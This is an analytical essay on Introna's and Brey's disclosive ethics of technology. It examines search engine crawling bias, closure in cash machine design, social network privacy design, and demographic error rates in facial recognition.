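# Lucas Introna's disclosive ethics of information technology

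## Philip Brey's disclosive computer ethics and the example of search engines

Disclosive ethics is a method for finding the values and exclusions built into technologies that seem neutral. Lucas Introna, who developed it, taught information systems at the University of Pretoria and the London School of Economics before moving to Lancaster University in England, where he became Professor of Organisation, Technology and Ethics in 2004. According to his staff profile, Lancaster University's *Professor Lucas Introna*, his work draws mostly on phenomenology, the philosophical study of how things appear in experience. The staff page of the university's *Centre for Technological Futures* now lists him as an emeritus professor. He wants to show how a technical decision that nobody thought of as moral, such as the rule a search engine uses to pick which pages to read, can serve some people and exclude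 others. In papers from 2005 and 2007, he built the method on an earlier proposal by the Dutch philosopher Philip Brey, who had called his version "disclosive computer ethics" in 2000.

### The tool view

Both men reject the tool view, the intuitive belief that technology is neutral and only people's uses of it are good or bad. Brey (2009), in *Values in Technology and Disclosive Computer Ethics*, illustrates the view with a hammer, which can be used to drive nails, kill someone, flatten dough or hold down a pile of paper. No single effect occurs in all of these uses, so an ethics of hammers would seem to have nothing to study except what people do with them.

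Brey replies that a consequence can be built into an artefact if it recurs across the artefact's central uses, even if it doesn't occur in every use. Central uses are the common and accepted ones that keep the artefact in production. Driving is the central use of petrol cars, and nearly all driving burns fuel, makes noise and pollutes. People also use the cars as museum pieces, barricades and shelters from the rain, but nobody would go on making them for those purposes. Brey calls such consequences strong tendencies rather than necessities, since an owner could fit a device that captures the exhaust. He treats an embedded value as a special case of a built-in consequence. Software full of spyware, for example, harms privacy in all its typical uses, so the harm is a feature of the software as well as of somebody's conduct. Brey says explicitly that this doesn't make a program a moral agent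 or a fit target for blame.

The argument works better for some artefacts than for others. Brey grants that simple hand tools have few consequences of their own, and that built-in consequences are easier to find where the setting is fixed. He adapts an example from the political theorist Langdon Winner, in which an overpass six feet high blocks all taller traffic. If it crosses the main road to an island, in a region where most black residents travel by bus and most white residents by car, it keeps most black residents away. The moral problem depends mostly on the surroundings, as a defender of the tool view could point out, but an engineer who knows the surroundings and sets the height has still decided who gets to the island. A study of how people drive would not reveal that decision.

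Introna puts more weight on the decisions of designers and users than on tendencies. In his view, by settling on one option, they include some people's interests and put others' out of reach, a process he calls closure.

### Brey's method

Brey (2000) made the original proposal in *Disclosive Computer Ethics*, which begins by criticising how applied ethicists usually work. They pick a practice that is already controversial, clarify the concepts and gather the facts, and then apply moral principles and weigh the arguments. An ethicist writing on late-term abortion might analyse the concept of a person and describe the stages of fetal development and the medical procedures before applying moral principles. Computer ethicists had followed the same pattern with software theft, hacking, electronic monitoring and internet pornography.

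Brey finds two limits in this standard model. First, it begins with existing controversies, so it misses practices that matter morally but that people do not generally recognise as controversial, which he calls morally opaque. Some are opaque because few people know about them. Most internet users in 2000, for example, had little idea how others could monitor them online. Others are familiar but look innocent, and his example is the search engine, which seems only to help people find things. Second, the model concentrates on what people do with computers and takes the computers as given, so it in effect accepts the tool view without arguing for it.

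A disclosive study reverses the usual order of work by examining a technology before applying moral theory. In the first stage, the researcher examines the technology from the point of view of a value, defined only loosely, as an ordinary person would understand it, and tentatively identifies features that tend to undermine or support that value. In the second stage, the researcher uses moral theory, and perhaps develops it further, to reach a more exact judgement and some guidance for policy. Brey again uses search engines as his example, this time with informational privacy as the value. The researcher starts from the rough idea that people should control the disclosure of information about themselves, and asks whether search engines weaken that control.

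Brey allows researchers to begin with a theory of privacy but advises against it. Readers who reject the theory can reject the whole study, even if they might have accepted its finding in plain terms. A theory also brings its own vocabulary and empirical assumptions, so researchers may see what it led them to expect. The first reason seems stronger to me, because a loose definition also carries assumptions, though less visible ones.

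Brey starts from four values: justice, autonomy, democracy and privacy. He picks these because nearly everyone accepts them in some form, and he leaves the list open. Justice means that people should not gain or lose unfairly, above all in basic goods such as rights, opportunities, income and the social bases of self-respect. Autonomy is the ability to form one's own goals and act on them. A computer system can weaken it by making users dependent on the system or on those who run it. For democracy, Brey wants researchers to examine who controls information, because that control has become a source of political power. Privacy covers both freedom from observation and control over personal data.

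The work then divides into three levels, which a companion article, Brey (2000), in *Method in Computer Ethics*, illustrates with an electronic credit rating system. At the disclosure level, computer scientists, social scientists and philosophers would together look for groups that the system treats unfairly in the everyday sense of the word. At the theoretical level, philosophers would refine the concept of fairness if the case showed that existing theory fell short. At the application level, someone with philosophical skill and a solid grasp of the technology would use the theory and findings to reach a verdict. Mainstream computer ethics needs only the last two levels. In a dispute over anonymous speech online, for instance, everybody can already see what the practice is and why it matters. Brey therefore offers disclosive studies as a complement to mainstream computer ethics.

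### How a search engine chooses what to read

Brey's best example came from Introna's own work with Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher who works on values in computing. In *Shaping the web*, first published in 2000, Introna and Nissenbaum (2007) argued that search engines systematically exclude certain sites and kinds of site in favour of others, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident. Introna returned to the case in 2007, with more attention to the crawler, the program that fetches web pages for the engine to index.

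A crawler starts from one page, adds the links on it to a queue, fetches the next page in the queue and repeats. The order matters because no crawler has ever been able to fetch everything. In 1999 the computer scientists Steve Lawrence and Lee Giles estimated that no search engine indexed more than about 16% of the web, which then had some 800 million pages. In 2005 Antonio Gulli and Alessio Signorini estimated that the web had 11.5 billion pages and that the largest index held roughly 70% of them. Coverage had improved greatly, but that index still left out some three billion pages, several times the whole web of 1999.

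So the crawler needs a rule for which pages to fetch first. In 1998 Cho, Garcia-Molina and Page, in *Efficient crawling through URL ordering*, set out several measures of a page's importance; the third of them, Larry Page, co-founded Google the same year. Introna discusses three of the measures. Backlink count is the number of links that point to a page. PageRank also counts links, but gives more weight to a link from a page that is itself important. If pages $T_1$ to $T_n$ link to page $P$, and $c_i$ is the number of links going out from page $T_i$, then

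$$I_R(P) = (1-d) + d\left(\frac{I_R(T_1)}{c_1} + \dots + \frac{I_R(T_n)}{c_n}\right)$$

where $d$ is a constant that Cho and colleagues set at 0.9 in their experiments. Each page thus divides its own score among the pages it links to. The location measure looks only at the address: a crawler may prefer addresses ending in ".com", or those with fewer slashes. The 1998 list also has a measure that Introna leaves out, the similarity of a page's text to a query, and it matters later because it has nothing to do with popularity.

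When a crawler has read only part of the web, the link measures leave out any links from pages it has not yet read.

Suppose a games page and a page listing community services are both in the queue, and the crawler has room for one. It has found 40 links to the games page and 5 to the services page. Another 7 small local sites link to the services page, but the crawler hasn't reached them. If every linking page has a score of 1 and carries 20 outgoing links, the games page scores 0.1 + 0.9 × (40/20) = 1.9, and the services page 0.1 + 0.9 × (5/20) = 0.325. The games page is also at the top of a ".com" site, while the services page is three folders down on a council's site. The games page therefore ranks higher on all three measures, and the crawler fetches it. People can now find it through the search engine, and ten of them link to it. On the next round it has 50 links and a score of 2.35,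 while the services page, which nobody has found by searching, still scores 0.325.

Introna worried about this feedback loop, in which pages already in the index attract links and links get pages into the index. No one at the search company has decided that games matter more than housing advice. Batya Friedman and Nissenbaum, whose study of bias Brey draws on, would call this a technical bias because it comes from a limit or simplification in the design rather than from anyone's prejudice.

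The engineers' own results partly support the worry. Cho and colleagues tested their measures on about 179,000 pages at Stanford University and found that a crawler ordering pages by backlinks tended to get stuck in clusters of pages that linked to one another. This bias got worse as the crawl went on. PageRank did better, but on one research group's site of about 1,100 pages, every ordering sometimes did worse than picking pages at random. Most pages there had fewer than ten backlinks, and a page's count depended largely on whether its author liked to cross-link. Community services pages probably resemble that small site more than the university as a whole.

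### Does the loop make the rich richer?

The evidence on whether the loop operates across the whole web goes partly against Introna. *The egalitarian effect of search engines* (Fortunato, Menczer and colleagues, 2006) compared the predictions of two models with actual traffic to 28,164 sites. If people only followed links, a page with ten times as many links should get about ten times the traffic. If they only used search engines, and mostly clicked on the top results, traffic should grow as the number of links to the power of 1.8, so ten times the links would bring about sixty times the traffic. Actual traffic grew more slowly than either model predicted, and less-linked sites got more visitors than expected.

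Fortunato and colleagues explain the surprise by the content of queries. Most searches match only a small part of the web, and within that part an obscure page can rank near the top. When someone searches for the name of a town and "debt advice", the council's page does not compete with a games company's. This is a good explanation, and it undermines any simple claim that search engines send everyone to the same popular sites. But it does not address which pages the crawler finds. The researchers drew most of their sample from Yahoo's random page service and the rest from a list of the most visited sites, so a page that no engine had found had little chance of being included. Their traffic figures also mixed searching with other browsing. They tested how attention was distributed among pages people could already find, and the services page in the example was not one of those.

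Later theoretical work suggests that the result is conditional. In the model of *Opinion Dynamics via Search Engines (and other Algorithmic Gatekeepers)* (2018), popularity determines ranking, and a parameter measures how strongly users favour top-ranked websites. When that parameter is above 1 and one of two websites that users consider equally good starts with a higher ranking, that website gains a growing share of the clicks. This numerical example does not measure real users' behaviour, but it shows that an early advantage can be enough to give one website a growing lead over an equally good one.

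Laura Granka, who worked at Google while at Stanford, replied more broadly in *The Politics of Search*. Granka (2010) argues that critics overrate PageRank, since by 2008 Google combined more than 200 signals, including the words on the page and what users clicked. She cites experiments in which researchers secretly reversed the order of results. People took longer, clicked on more results and went further down the list, so they do not simply take what comes first. Introna and Nissenbaum had called for public oversight and for disclosure of the ranking algorithms. Granka answers that full disclosure would mostly help spammers, and that researchers should measure diversity query by query instead of adding up traffic across the web. The suggestion about measurement is a good one, but she acknowledges that nobody had yet done such research, so neither the diversity she expected nor the bias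 she doubted had been measured.

Google began putting AI-written summaries above its links in 2024, and by 2026 many people read these summaries, or ask a chatbot, and never open the source pages. A services page can now be in the index, and even supply the answer, without gaining a visitor who might link to it.

### The 2007 rejoinder

The journal that published Brey's proposal later published a more basic objection to it. The abstract of *Disclosive computer ethics?* accuses Brey of merely shifting the focus of mainstream computer ethics to issues he considers important. The dblp bibliography *SIGCAS Computers and Society, Volume 37* lists John G. Messerly as the paper's author and June 2007 as its date.

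Brey had conceded part of this in advance. He admits that one must already be able to tell what is morally important to describe a technology in a way that reveals its moral importance, so some values are needed before the study begins. But he argues that these need not be his own. It is enough to show, for example, that a design distributes power unequally or reduces privacy as most people understand it. In 2009 he called such shared values "public values" and added that they are preferable for the practical reason that people are more likely to act on findings stated in terms they share.

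I think this largely answers the charge as Messerly words it. A practice is opaque when people don't know about it or don't see what it does, and that doesn't depend on Brey's preferences. Someone who has never heard of online monitoring may object strongly, by their own standards, when they learn of it. The change is also more than one of topic, because a researcher who studies the design can recommend changing it, whereas mainstream computer ethicists had mostly looked for rules about use.

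The objection still has force in the search engine case. Brey describes studies of justice as looking for unequal distributions of social goods "for which no immediate justification exists". A search company can justify its ranking by saying that people link to pages they find useful, so a page with many links deserves its place. Introna and Nissenbaum would reply that the web ought to give everyone a chance to be heard. Both sides accept justice as a value, but the loose definition cannot settle which of them is right about links. In the first stage, the researcher can establish that the services page loses out, and how, but will eventually have to take a side to call the loss unfair.

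Starting from shared values also makes it easy to miss a harm that nobody has a word for yet. Brey leaves room for new values at his theoretical level, but a study reaches that level only after someone has chosen what to look for. In 2005, Introna objected to choosing the values in advance at all. Brey replied that leaving them open would make disclosive ethics more descriptive than he had proposed.

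## How technologies close themselves to scrutiny

Introna begins by asking what other forms a technology could have taken and who would have been better off with one of them, whereas Brey begins with a value. *Disclosive ethics and information technology* (Introna, 2005) describes design as a process that hides people's decisions inside "black boxes", which other people then build into larger networks of machines and practices. Introna's 2007 paper, *Maintaining the reversibility of foldings*, adds an account of how people and tools shape each other.

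### People and their tools

Introna gives the example of a consultant with a mobile phone. He thinks the phone changes what a consultant is, whereas on the tool view it only gives her a quicker way to talk to clients. Clients come to expect an answer at any hour, and she plans her work around being reachable. The phone is useful to her only because so many people already work this way. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenological Approaches to Ethics and Information Technology*, Introna writes that a person with a mobile phone shows up to others as "contactable". He calls the relationship between people and technology co-constitution, because each helps to make the other what it is.

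The encyclopedia entry compares this with two other views. On the tool view, researchers take the finished phone as given and study its impact. Social constructivists reply that designers chose the phone's features from many options, under cultural, political and economic pressure, and that users then put it to unexpected uses. Phenomenologists accept both accounts but consider them incomplete, because people must already see the world in a certain way before they want such a device. The philosopher Martin Heidegger thought that modern people see the world as a stock of resources, so that a river looks to them like a site for a hydroelectric plant. Similarly, they tend to see communication as a problem that needs a technical solution.

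The philosopher Andrew Feenberg objects that many people have close relationships with artefacts that do not fit Heidegger's description. His objection does little to weaken disclosive ethics, which does not depend on Heidegger's claim about the whole modern age. It needs only the constructivist claim that a technology could have been different, since otherwise there would be no design decision to examine.

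Introna takes the idea of the fold from Bruno Latour, a French sociologist of science. Latour's example is a hammer. The ore in its head is far older than the tree that supplied its handle, and a factory put the two together only a few years ago. The mine, the forest and the factory are in different places, and different people worked in each. All of this is folded into the hammer, but somebody driving a nail sees none of it. Latour also thinks that tools change their users' aims, which he calls a detour. A tool gives people new things to want and do, so they rarely end up exactly where they meant to go.

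With a hammer, the hidden history is mostly harmless. With software, the folds may contain a decision about whom the system will serve.

### Closure

Designers cannot keep every option open, because a machine needs a particular shape and users have to settle on a way of working with it. This closure is necessary for any technology to work, but it always rules out some options and excludes the people those options would have served.

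Introna explains the politics of closure through the British philosopher Simon Critchley, who draws on the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's idea of hegemony. In *Ethics, Politics and Radical Democracy*, Critchley (2002) describes hegemony as the attempt to fix the meaning of social relations through decisions that could have gone another way. Those who succeed usually hide that they decided anything. For example, a nationalist who says that Kosovo always was and always will be Serbian presents a political claim as a historical fact. Critchley thinks that every society works like this and that a democracy differs because its citizens know it. He cites the 2000 American presidential election, when voters argued about the layout of the ballot in Palm Beach County and the scraps of paper left on punched cards, which most of them had probably never thought of as political.

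Introna wants people to notice technical details in the same way, without waiting for a disputed election. He distinguishes four forms of closure: closed from the start, closing, enclosing and enclosed. The cash machine, an example from *Picturing Algorithmic Surveillance* (Introna and Wood, 2004), can illustrate all four.

Some options are closed from the start. The designers of a cash machine assume a customer who can see and read the screen, remember a PIN and type it in. They are trying to make ordinary transactions more efficient for an average customer, so they never consider whether to exclude blind customers. Closing happens when the designers compare options and pick one, such as a keypad height that suits people who are standing. Enclosing happens later, as the bank and its customers build other practices around the machine. For example, the bank closes branches or begins to charge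 for counter service. Finally, the design is enclosed once so much depends on it that hardly anyone can reopen the decision. By then the branch has gone, the bank owns thousands of identical machines, and a customer who cannot use one has no staff there to complain to.

Introna and Wood point out that the result can look like a deliberate strategy to keep disabled people from their money, even though nobody planned it. The designers wanted efficient transactions and the managers wanted lower costs.

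### Opaque technology

Introna worries more about technologies whose effects people cannot see, which he calls opaque, than about transparent ones. When a transparent technology fails someone, such as a customer in a wheelchair who can't reach the keypad, that person knows what has gone wrong. In the 2004 paper, he and David Wood, then a researcher at the University of Newcastle, drew five contrasts between "silent" and "salient" technology, their earlier terms for opaque and transparent.

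| Opaque technology | Transparent technology |
|---|---|
| Hidden inside something else | Conspicuous, on the surface |
| Works with little involvement from users | Needs users to take an active part |
| Has open-ended uses | Has a stable use |
| Obscure in its form, operation and outcome | Clear in its form, operation and outcome |
| Mobile, as software | Fixed in place, as hardware |

These are matters of degree, and a technology can be opaque in one respect and transparent in another. The cash machine stands in plain view and does nothing until someone presses a key, yet it still excludes some people. Opacity makes exclusion harder to discover, and therefore harder to challenge, but it doesn't cause the exclusion. Introna and Wood compare a new motorway with cameras in a public place. Governments consult residents and study the likely impact before they build the motorway, because informed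 people understand how it will affect them. They seldom do so for the cameras, let alone for software added to them later.

Introna gives two reasons why software is especially hard to inspect. Companies own the code and keep it secret, and even a researcher who reads every line may still not have read what the machine does, because the computer translates the instructions through several layers before they become currents in a chip. In 2004 he and Wood treated both reasons as parts of a single problem and added a third, that some systems use statistical methods only a handful of experts can interpret, and these systems behave in ways that surprise even those experts.

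These points are not equally strong. Secrecy is an obstacle, but seldom a complete one. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that an organisation can reveal a system's objective, the features it weighs, the sources of its training data or its validation results while withholding other details. It can also describe its methods in general terms without giving away trade secrets or helping people to game the system. This would partly address Granka's concern about search engine spammers, although the organisation would still decide what stays hidden.

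The point about translation is weaker as Introna states it, because programmers routinely check that a running program was built from a given source. An outsider usually can't do this when the program runs on a company's own servers and the company can change it overnight. The remaining difficulty is that experts may not understand a system even with full access to it, and this has become more important as more systems learn their rules from data.

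### Tracing a choice, and keeping it reversible

The papers imply a procedure in which a researcher takes a technical choice, however minor, and asks what alternatives it ruled out. She then traces the choice through the practices that grow up around the technology to the social order those practices support. At each stage she asks who is left out and whether they have any way to object.

Suppose that 10,000 people in a town have bank accounts and 300 of them cannot use the cash machine. While the branch is open, those 300 wait in a queue that others avoid. When the branch closes, they have to travel to another town or give a relative their card and PIN. The machine has not changed, so a researcher who tested only the machine would record a 3% failure rate both times and miss that an inconvenience had become a loss of independent access to money.

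It is less clear where the tracing should stop. Introna and Wood admit that nobody can say where these networks begin or end, or reliably separate designers from users and winners from losers. This is better read as a warning that findings are provisional. Taken strictly, it would undermine the method, because a researcher who cannot tell winners from losers cannot say who is left out. A researcher also has to choose which details to follow, so every disclosive study involves some closure of its own.

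Introna recommends reversibility, or in the phrase he takes from Latour, maintaining "the reversibility of foldings". This means keeping a technology open to scrutiny and change, not returning it to an earlier state. The bank could add spoken instructions to its machines, keep one counter open, and give somebody the authority to act on complaints. It would not have to scrap the machines and reopen every branch. But people rely on a standard partly because it stays the same, and a bank that reconsidered its keypad every month would serve its customers badly. Introna accepts that some closure has to hold for a time, so the practical question is how hard it should be for excluded people to reopen it.

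### Where Introna differs from Brey

Brey and Introna both use the word "opaque", but Brey applies it to practices whose moral importance people miss, and Introna to technologies that people cannot easily examine. The low overpass in the previous section is opaque only in Brey's sense, since drivers see just a bridge, but any passer-by could measure it. Online monitoring is now opaque only in Introna's sense. Many people object to it, but few could find out how a given company does it.

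Introna refuses to choose values in advance, which is a weakness on Brey's terms. Brey writes that investigating how computers affect the distribution of wealth and power "is not in itself a study in ethics", though he would count it as useful material for one. By that standard, much of what Introna proposes is preparation for ethics. Introna would reply that ethics belongs in every exercise of power, including decisions that nobody has yet connected with a value. But with a named value, the researcher has a reason to follow one detail and ignore another, and readers can tell whether she has found anything wrong.

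Brey and Introna disagree because they have different ideas of what ethics is. Brey's studies end in a verdict, while Introna describes disclosive ethics as "ongoing questioning", which never reaches a final one. Comparing the two in *Ethics and Social Networking Sites*, Light and McGrath (2010) add that Introna states his philosophical commitments from the outset, whereas Brey tries to postpone theory. Introna's openness about his assumptions counts in his favour, but it does not supply a standard of judgement.

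### Which exclusions are wrong?

If every closure excludes someone, exclusion alone can't show that a design is wrong. A door lock, for example, rightly excludes burglars.

Introna recognises this. He is concerned with people's legitimate interests, and he allows that politics can be good as well as bad. That deals with the burglar, but it leaves open which interests are legitimate. A blind customer plainly has a legitimate interest in reaching her own money, but it is much harder to say whether a website owner has one in appearing on the first page of search results, and Introna gives no general test.

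Critchley pressed Laclau on almost the same point. If every political order is hegemonic, he asked, what is the difference between hegemony and democratic hegemony? Laclau could say that democratic decisions are more inclusive or more equal, but then he would be relying on a moral standard from outside his theory. Or he could say that democracy is just what is happening, but then he could no longer use the theory to criticise anything. Critchley called this a "normative deficit". His remedy was an ethics of unlimited responsibility to other people, and he was willing to say that democratic politics is simply better.

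Introna borrowed the idea that democracy depends on citizens knowing that decisions could have gone another way, and this offers a partial answer. If the idea is right, a closure is worse when it hides that a decision took place or leaves the people it excludes no way to contest it. Reversibility would then be a moral standard as well as practical advice. It would count against the bank that has shut its last branch and provides nowhere to complain. But a bank could announce that it will not serve blind customers, hold a public hearing on the policy every year, and never change it. Its decision would be visible and contestable but still unjust. To explain why, a critic needs a value such as equality, which is where Brey would have started.

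Stina Bengtsson, a media researcher at Södertörn University, makes a related complaint in *Ethics Exists in Communication* (2018), a London School of Economics working paper. She thinks disclosive ethics is useful for revealing power but works only in retrospect, needs a trained scholar, and gives little help in deciding what to do next. She prefers an "ethics of the ordinary", in which people develop moral judgement through everyday practice and conversation with others. Her example is her children, who made Siri say dirty words for fun until she removed it from her iPhone.

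She is right that showing who lost out from a design does not settle what should replace it. The charge that the method only looks backwards is less convincing, because a researcher can trace the assumptions in a prototype before anyone installs it, and Introna also makes four practical proposals, discussed with plagiarism detection below. Ordinary judgement cannot replace specialist work where a technology is opaque. A parent who can hear how her children talk to Siri has no similar way to notice that a search engine's crawler has skipped a page.

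### Who is responsible?

People can still be responsible for an outcome that nobody planned. Light and McGrath spread responsibility among designers, marketers, users and the technology. They reason that objects that can make a difference to what happens also have a capacity for ethical behaviour. Bengtsson rightly rejects this reading of Latour. A keypad affects who gets money, but it cannot give reasons, apologise or do better next time.

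In *Touching tactfully*, Introna draws on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas to describe a self that becomes responsible when it encounters another person, and whose place nobody else can take. On this view, people can't excuse themselves by saying that responsibility belongs to the system as a whole. But the view doesn't settle who should do what. The engineer, the branch manager and the next customer in the queue may all be responsible to the woman who cannot use the machine, but only some of them can change it.

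A more usable answer separates the overall pattern from the decisions that produced it. Nobody planned the whole exclusion, but somebody set the height of the keypad and somebody closed the branch, perhaps without knowing what the two decisions would do together. On this view, disclosure helps to create responsibility as well as locate it, because once a researcher shows these people the combined effect, they can no longer plead ignorance. Whoever can change the design then has a duty at least to reconsider it.

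### Facebook and LunarStorm

Two later studies tested these ideas by applying disclosive ethics to social networks, which users operate actively. Both are more than a decade old, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied the method by name.

Light and McGrath studied Facebook for two years, during which one of them used it almost every day. They recorded registration screen by screen. New users who gave their name and date of birth, apparently just to open an account, were already building a profile. The site then suggested Medics Index, an organisation the researcher had never heard of, as a friend, and he accepted because he saw no way to refuse. On the next page he noticed the word "skip" in small plain text, far from a large blue button for agreeing. By default, most of what people posted went only to friends, but anyone could find them in a search, and Facebook automatically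 submitted their profiles to outside search engines. The privacy link also became harder to find. In August 2008 Facebook moved it into a menu that appeared only when the mouse passed over it, and by February 2010 it was one of seven options in a list and had lost its padlock symbol.

Light and McGrath concluded that responsibility was too widely spread for it to make sense simply to tell the designers to clean up the site. Their evidence supports a conclusion harsher on the company. The designers could not fully control how users tagged people in photographs, including some who had no account. But the company chose the size of the blue button, the search defaults and the position of the privacy link, and it could have reversed those choices. The study is weaker on how users responded. The researcher found few people who had chosen the strictest settings, but he did not count them or establish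 why.

The Swedish case is a better example of unintended exclusion. Daniel Skog's *Ethical Aspects of Managing a Social Network Site* (2011) draws on Brey and on Light and McGrath, not directly on Introna. Skog spent five years studying LunarStorm, a network with more than a million active members, most of them teenagers, and interviewed members and administrators. One popular feature, Lajv, showed a member's message to everyone online for about 30 seconds. When the administrators learned that adult men were using it to approach children, they divided it by age, so that members over 20 and members under 18 no longer saw each other's messages.

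The division also shut out parents who had joined to keep an eye on their children. The administrators learned that parents used Lajv in this way only after they had made it impossible. Meanwhile, another website offered to generate false social security numbers that an adult could use to register as a teenager. Skog thinks the change probably made life somewhat harder for predators, though he has no figures for how many approaches it prevented. It may also have protected predators who lied about their age, because it removed the adults most likely to notice them.

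Skog argues that developers and users must share responsibility because nobody can reliably predict how people will use a design. This is reasonable for the parents, whose use of Lajv came as a surprise. It is less convincing for the false numbers, since by his own account the administrators knew their identity check was weak. They also made the change without announcing it and did not act when parents complained. Even if they could not foresee the exclusion, they could have reopened the decision once they knew about it.

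## Facial recognition and the effects of small biases

Facial recognition was Introna's main test case for disclosive ethics. People passing an airport camera cannot tell that software is comparing their faces with a list, so the technology is opaque in nearly every respect that he and Wood listed. In his 2005 paper, Introna argues that seemingly trivial differences in how well the software recognises each group can have serious political effects once people use it. He and Wood made the case in detail in their 2004 paper, when police had only recently begun to try the technology. At the 2001 Super Bowl in Tampa, Florida, police scanned the faces of 100,000 spectators to find wanted criminals. Many people were outraged when they found out, as Brey (2004) recounts in *Ethical Aspects of Facial Recognition Systems in Public Places*.

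### How a face becomes a template

Facial recognition software first finds a face in the camera image, adjusts the image to a standard form, and reduces it to a set of numbers called a template. It then compares that template with those in a database, known as the gallery. If two templates are similar enough, an alarm alerts an operator, who checks the match and decides what to do. Somebody has to set the threshold for "similar enough". A lower threshold catches more wanted people but also produces more false positives, or matches to the wrong person.

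FaceIt, a leading product of the time, could reduce a face to a template of 84 bytes, about the space that 84 letters take up, so it discarded nearly everything in the picture. Introna and Wood asked whom this reduction would favour, and they considered two families of algorithm.

Template-based algorithms compare each face with a standard face, calculated from a whole gallery, and record how it differs. If most people in the gallery are white, a Black or Asian face will tend to differ more from the standard, which may make it easier to pick out. Feature-based algorithms, such as the one in FaceIt, locate the eyes, nose and mouth, join these points into a net and measure its distances and angles. They use no standard face, so they have no bias at the outset. But their templates are close together, and get closer as the gallery grows, so an unusual face is again easier to pick out.

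As a greatly simplified example, suppose a template recorded only the distance between the eyes, and the five people in a gallery measured 61, 62, 63, 64 and 70 millimetres. If the measurement from a new photograph can be off by a millimetre, a result of 63 could match three of these people, but a result of 71 could match only the person who measured 70.

### The vendor test of 2002

This was a deduction about how the algorithms ought to behave. For evidence, Introna and Wood turned to a US government test of ten companies' systems, which Phillips, Grother and colleagues (2003) describe in *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002*. Eight of the companies took the largest part, which used 121,589 photographs of 37,437 people who had applied for American visas in Mexico. These were clear, frontal pictures against a plain background. The best system ranked the right person first in 73% of searches.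 With outdoor photographs, the best systems had a success rate of only about 50%.

Introna and Wood report both figures as holding at a false accept rate of 1%, but only the 50% figure does. The 73% comes from an identification test, in which the person was always in the gallery, so the software only had to rank the candidates and never had to reject a stranger. The 50% comes from a verification test, in which the software compares a face with the one stored picture of the person it is supposed to be. A 1% false accept rate there means that the software accepts one impostor in a hundred.

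Neither test resembles scanning a crowd with a camera, where most people are not on any list. Phillips and colleagues tested that task separately. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the best system detected and correctly identified 77% of the people on a watch list of 25, but only 56% when the list had 3,000 names. Introna and Wood could have made a stronger case against street surveillance with these figures than with the 73%.

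They were also interested in very large databases. The best system's identification rate was 85% with 800 people in the gallery, 83% with 1,600 and 73% with 37,437, a loss of two to three points for every doubling. Introna and Wood extended this to 5.5 million records, the approximate size of the British fingerprint database. Getting there from 37,437 takes about 7.2 doublings, and at 2.5 points each the rate falls to

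$$73 - 2.5 \times \log_2\left(\frac{5{,}500{,}000}{37{,}437}\right) \approx 73 - 18 = 55$$

or 55% in ideal conditions. For less than ideal conditions they give 32%, which is the outdoor figure of 50% minus the same 18 points. That subtraction is a mistake, because verification involves a single claimed identity and does not get harder as the database grows. The 55% is a fair rough estimate, although Phillips and colleagues warned that only a larger test could show whether the decline would continue at the same pace.

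Accuracy also fell by about five percentage points for each year between the two photographs. Introna and Wood expected these effects to add up to some extent in practice, but acknowledged that nobody knew how they would combine.

The makers of FaceIt claimed that it "performs equally well on all races and both genders", but the test results did not support this for sex, and identification rates also varied with age. All eight systems identified men more often than women, by six to nine percentage points for the top systems. The average identification rate for the top systems was 62% for people aged 18 to 22 and 74% for those aged 38 to 42. The gap between the sexes narrowed with age.

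The official overview gives the best system's rate as 78% for men and 79% for women, and Introna and Wood repeat these figures. The 79% contradicts the other results and is almost certainly a misprint. The gallery had nearly equal numbers of men and women, so an overall rate of 73% with 78% for men implies a rate in the high sixties for women. A figure of 69% would fit both the overall rate and the reported gap between men and women.

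The test could not show whether race affected recognition because nearly everyone in it was Mexican. The gallery did include 629 people born in China, and Grother (2004), in a supplement to *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002*, found them "markedly easier to recognize". Introna and Wood relied mainly on a 2003 study by the statistician Geof Givens and his colleagues, who used a template-based algorithm. The algorithm recognised Asian and African American faces more easily than white ones, and older people more easily than younger ones, but the study did not confirm the difference between men and women.

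Introna and Wood's reasoning predicts the result on race, but that result comes from one kind of algorithm. Givens, Beveridge and Draper later compared several algorithms and found that the effect of race varied between them. It was therefore not safe to assume that minorities would be easier to recognise with whatever product an airport might buy.

### Alarms, operators and databases

Introna and Wood concede that a difference of five to ten points looks trivial, but they argue that the practices people build around the software make it serious.

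A facial recognition system will raise many false alarms when the database is large, the photographs are old and the light is poor. Operators may start to ignore all the alarms, which makes the system useless. Police in Tampa abandoned their system because of the false alarms, apparently without having made a single correct identification. Operators may instead raise the threshold so that only close matches set off the alarm. Introna and Wood expect the groups that are easiest to recognise to account for more of the remaining alarms, including the false ones.

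The operators will also take those alarms more seriously, because they believe the system is now stricter. People are bad at matching unfamiliar faces under pressure, so operators who see little resemblance may assume that the software has detected something they missed. Any suspicion they already have of minorities will make this easier to believe. If the guards then keep a record of the people they wrongly stopped, as a precaution, those people may attract attention again. Together, these steps can lead to minorities being treated worse without anyone deciding to do so.

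As evidence, Introna and Wood offer a single anecdote from Fresno Yosemite International Airport in California, where the system produced about one false positive for every 750 passengers. Soon after the airport began using the system, it raised an alarm for a man whose appearance suggested Middle Eastern origins. The FBI detained him, and he spent the night in a hotel and flew the next day. Introna and Wood suggest that the agents may have held him in case the system had detected something they had missed.

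The story shows that an innocent person can lose a day to a false alarm, but not why the software picked him. At that rate, an airport with 3,000 passengers a day would have about four false alarms daily, and the anecdote leaves out who the other people falsely flagged were and whether anyone detained them.

### The missing error rate

The argument also depends on the assumption, which Introna and Wood do not justify, that people who are easier to identify are more often wrongly stopped. The identification rate applies only to people on the list, but wrongful stops happen to people who are not on it and depend on the false positive rate.

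Suppose 20,000 people walk past a camera in a day, half from group A and half from group B, and ten people in each group are on a watch list. The software identifies 80% of the listed people in group A and 70% in group B, so it raises eight correct alarms for group A and seven for group B. The number of wrong alarms could be any of the following.

| False positive rate | Wrong alarms, group A | Wrong alarms, group B |
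|---|---|---|
| 0.1% for both groups | 10 | 10 |
| 0.05% for A, 0.2% for B | 5 | 20 |
| 0.2% for A, 0.05% for B | 20 | 5 |

Group A is easier to identify in every row, yet its members are wrongly stopped more often only in the last.

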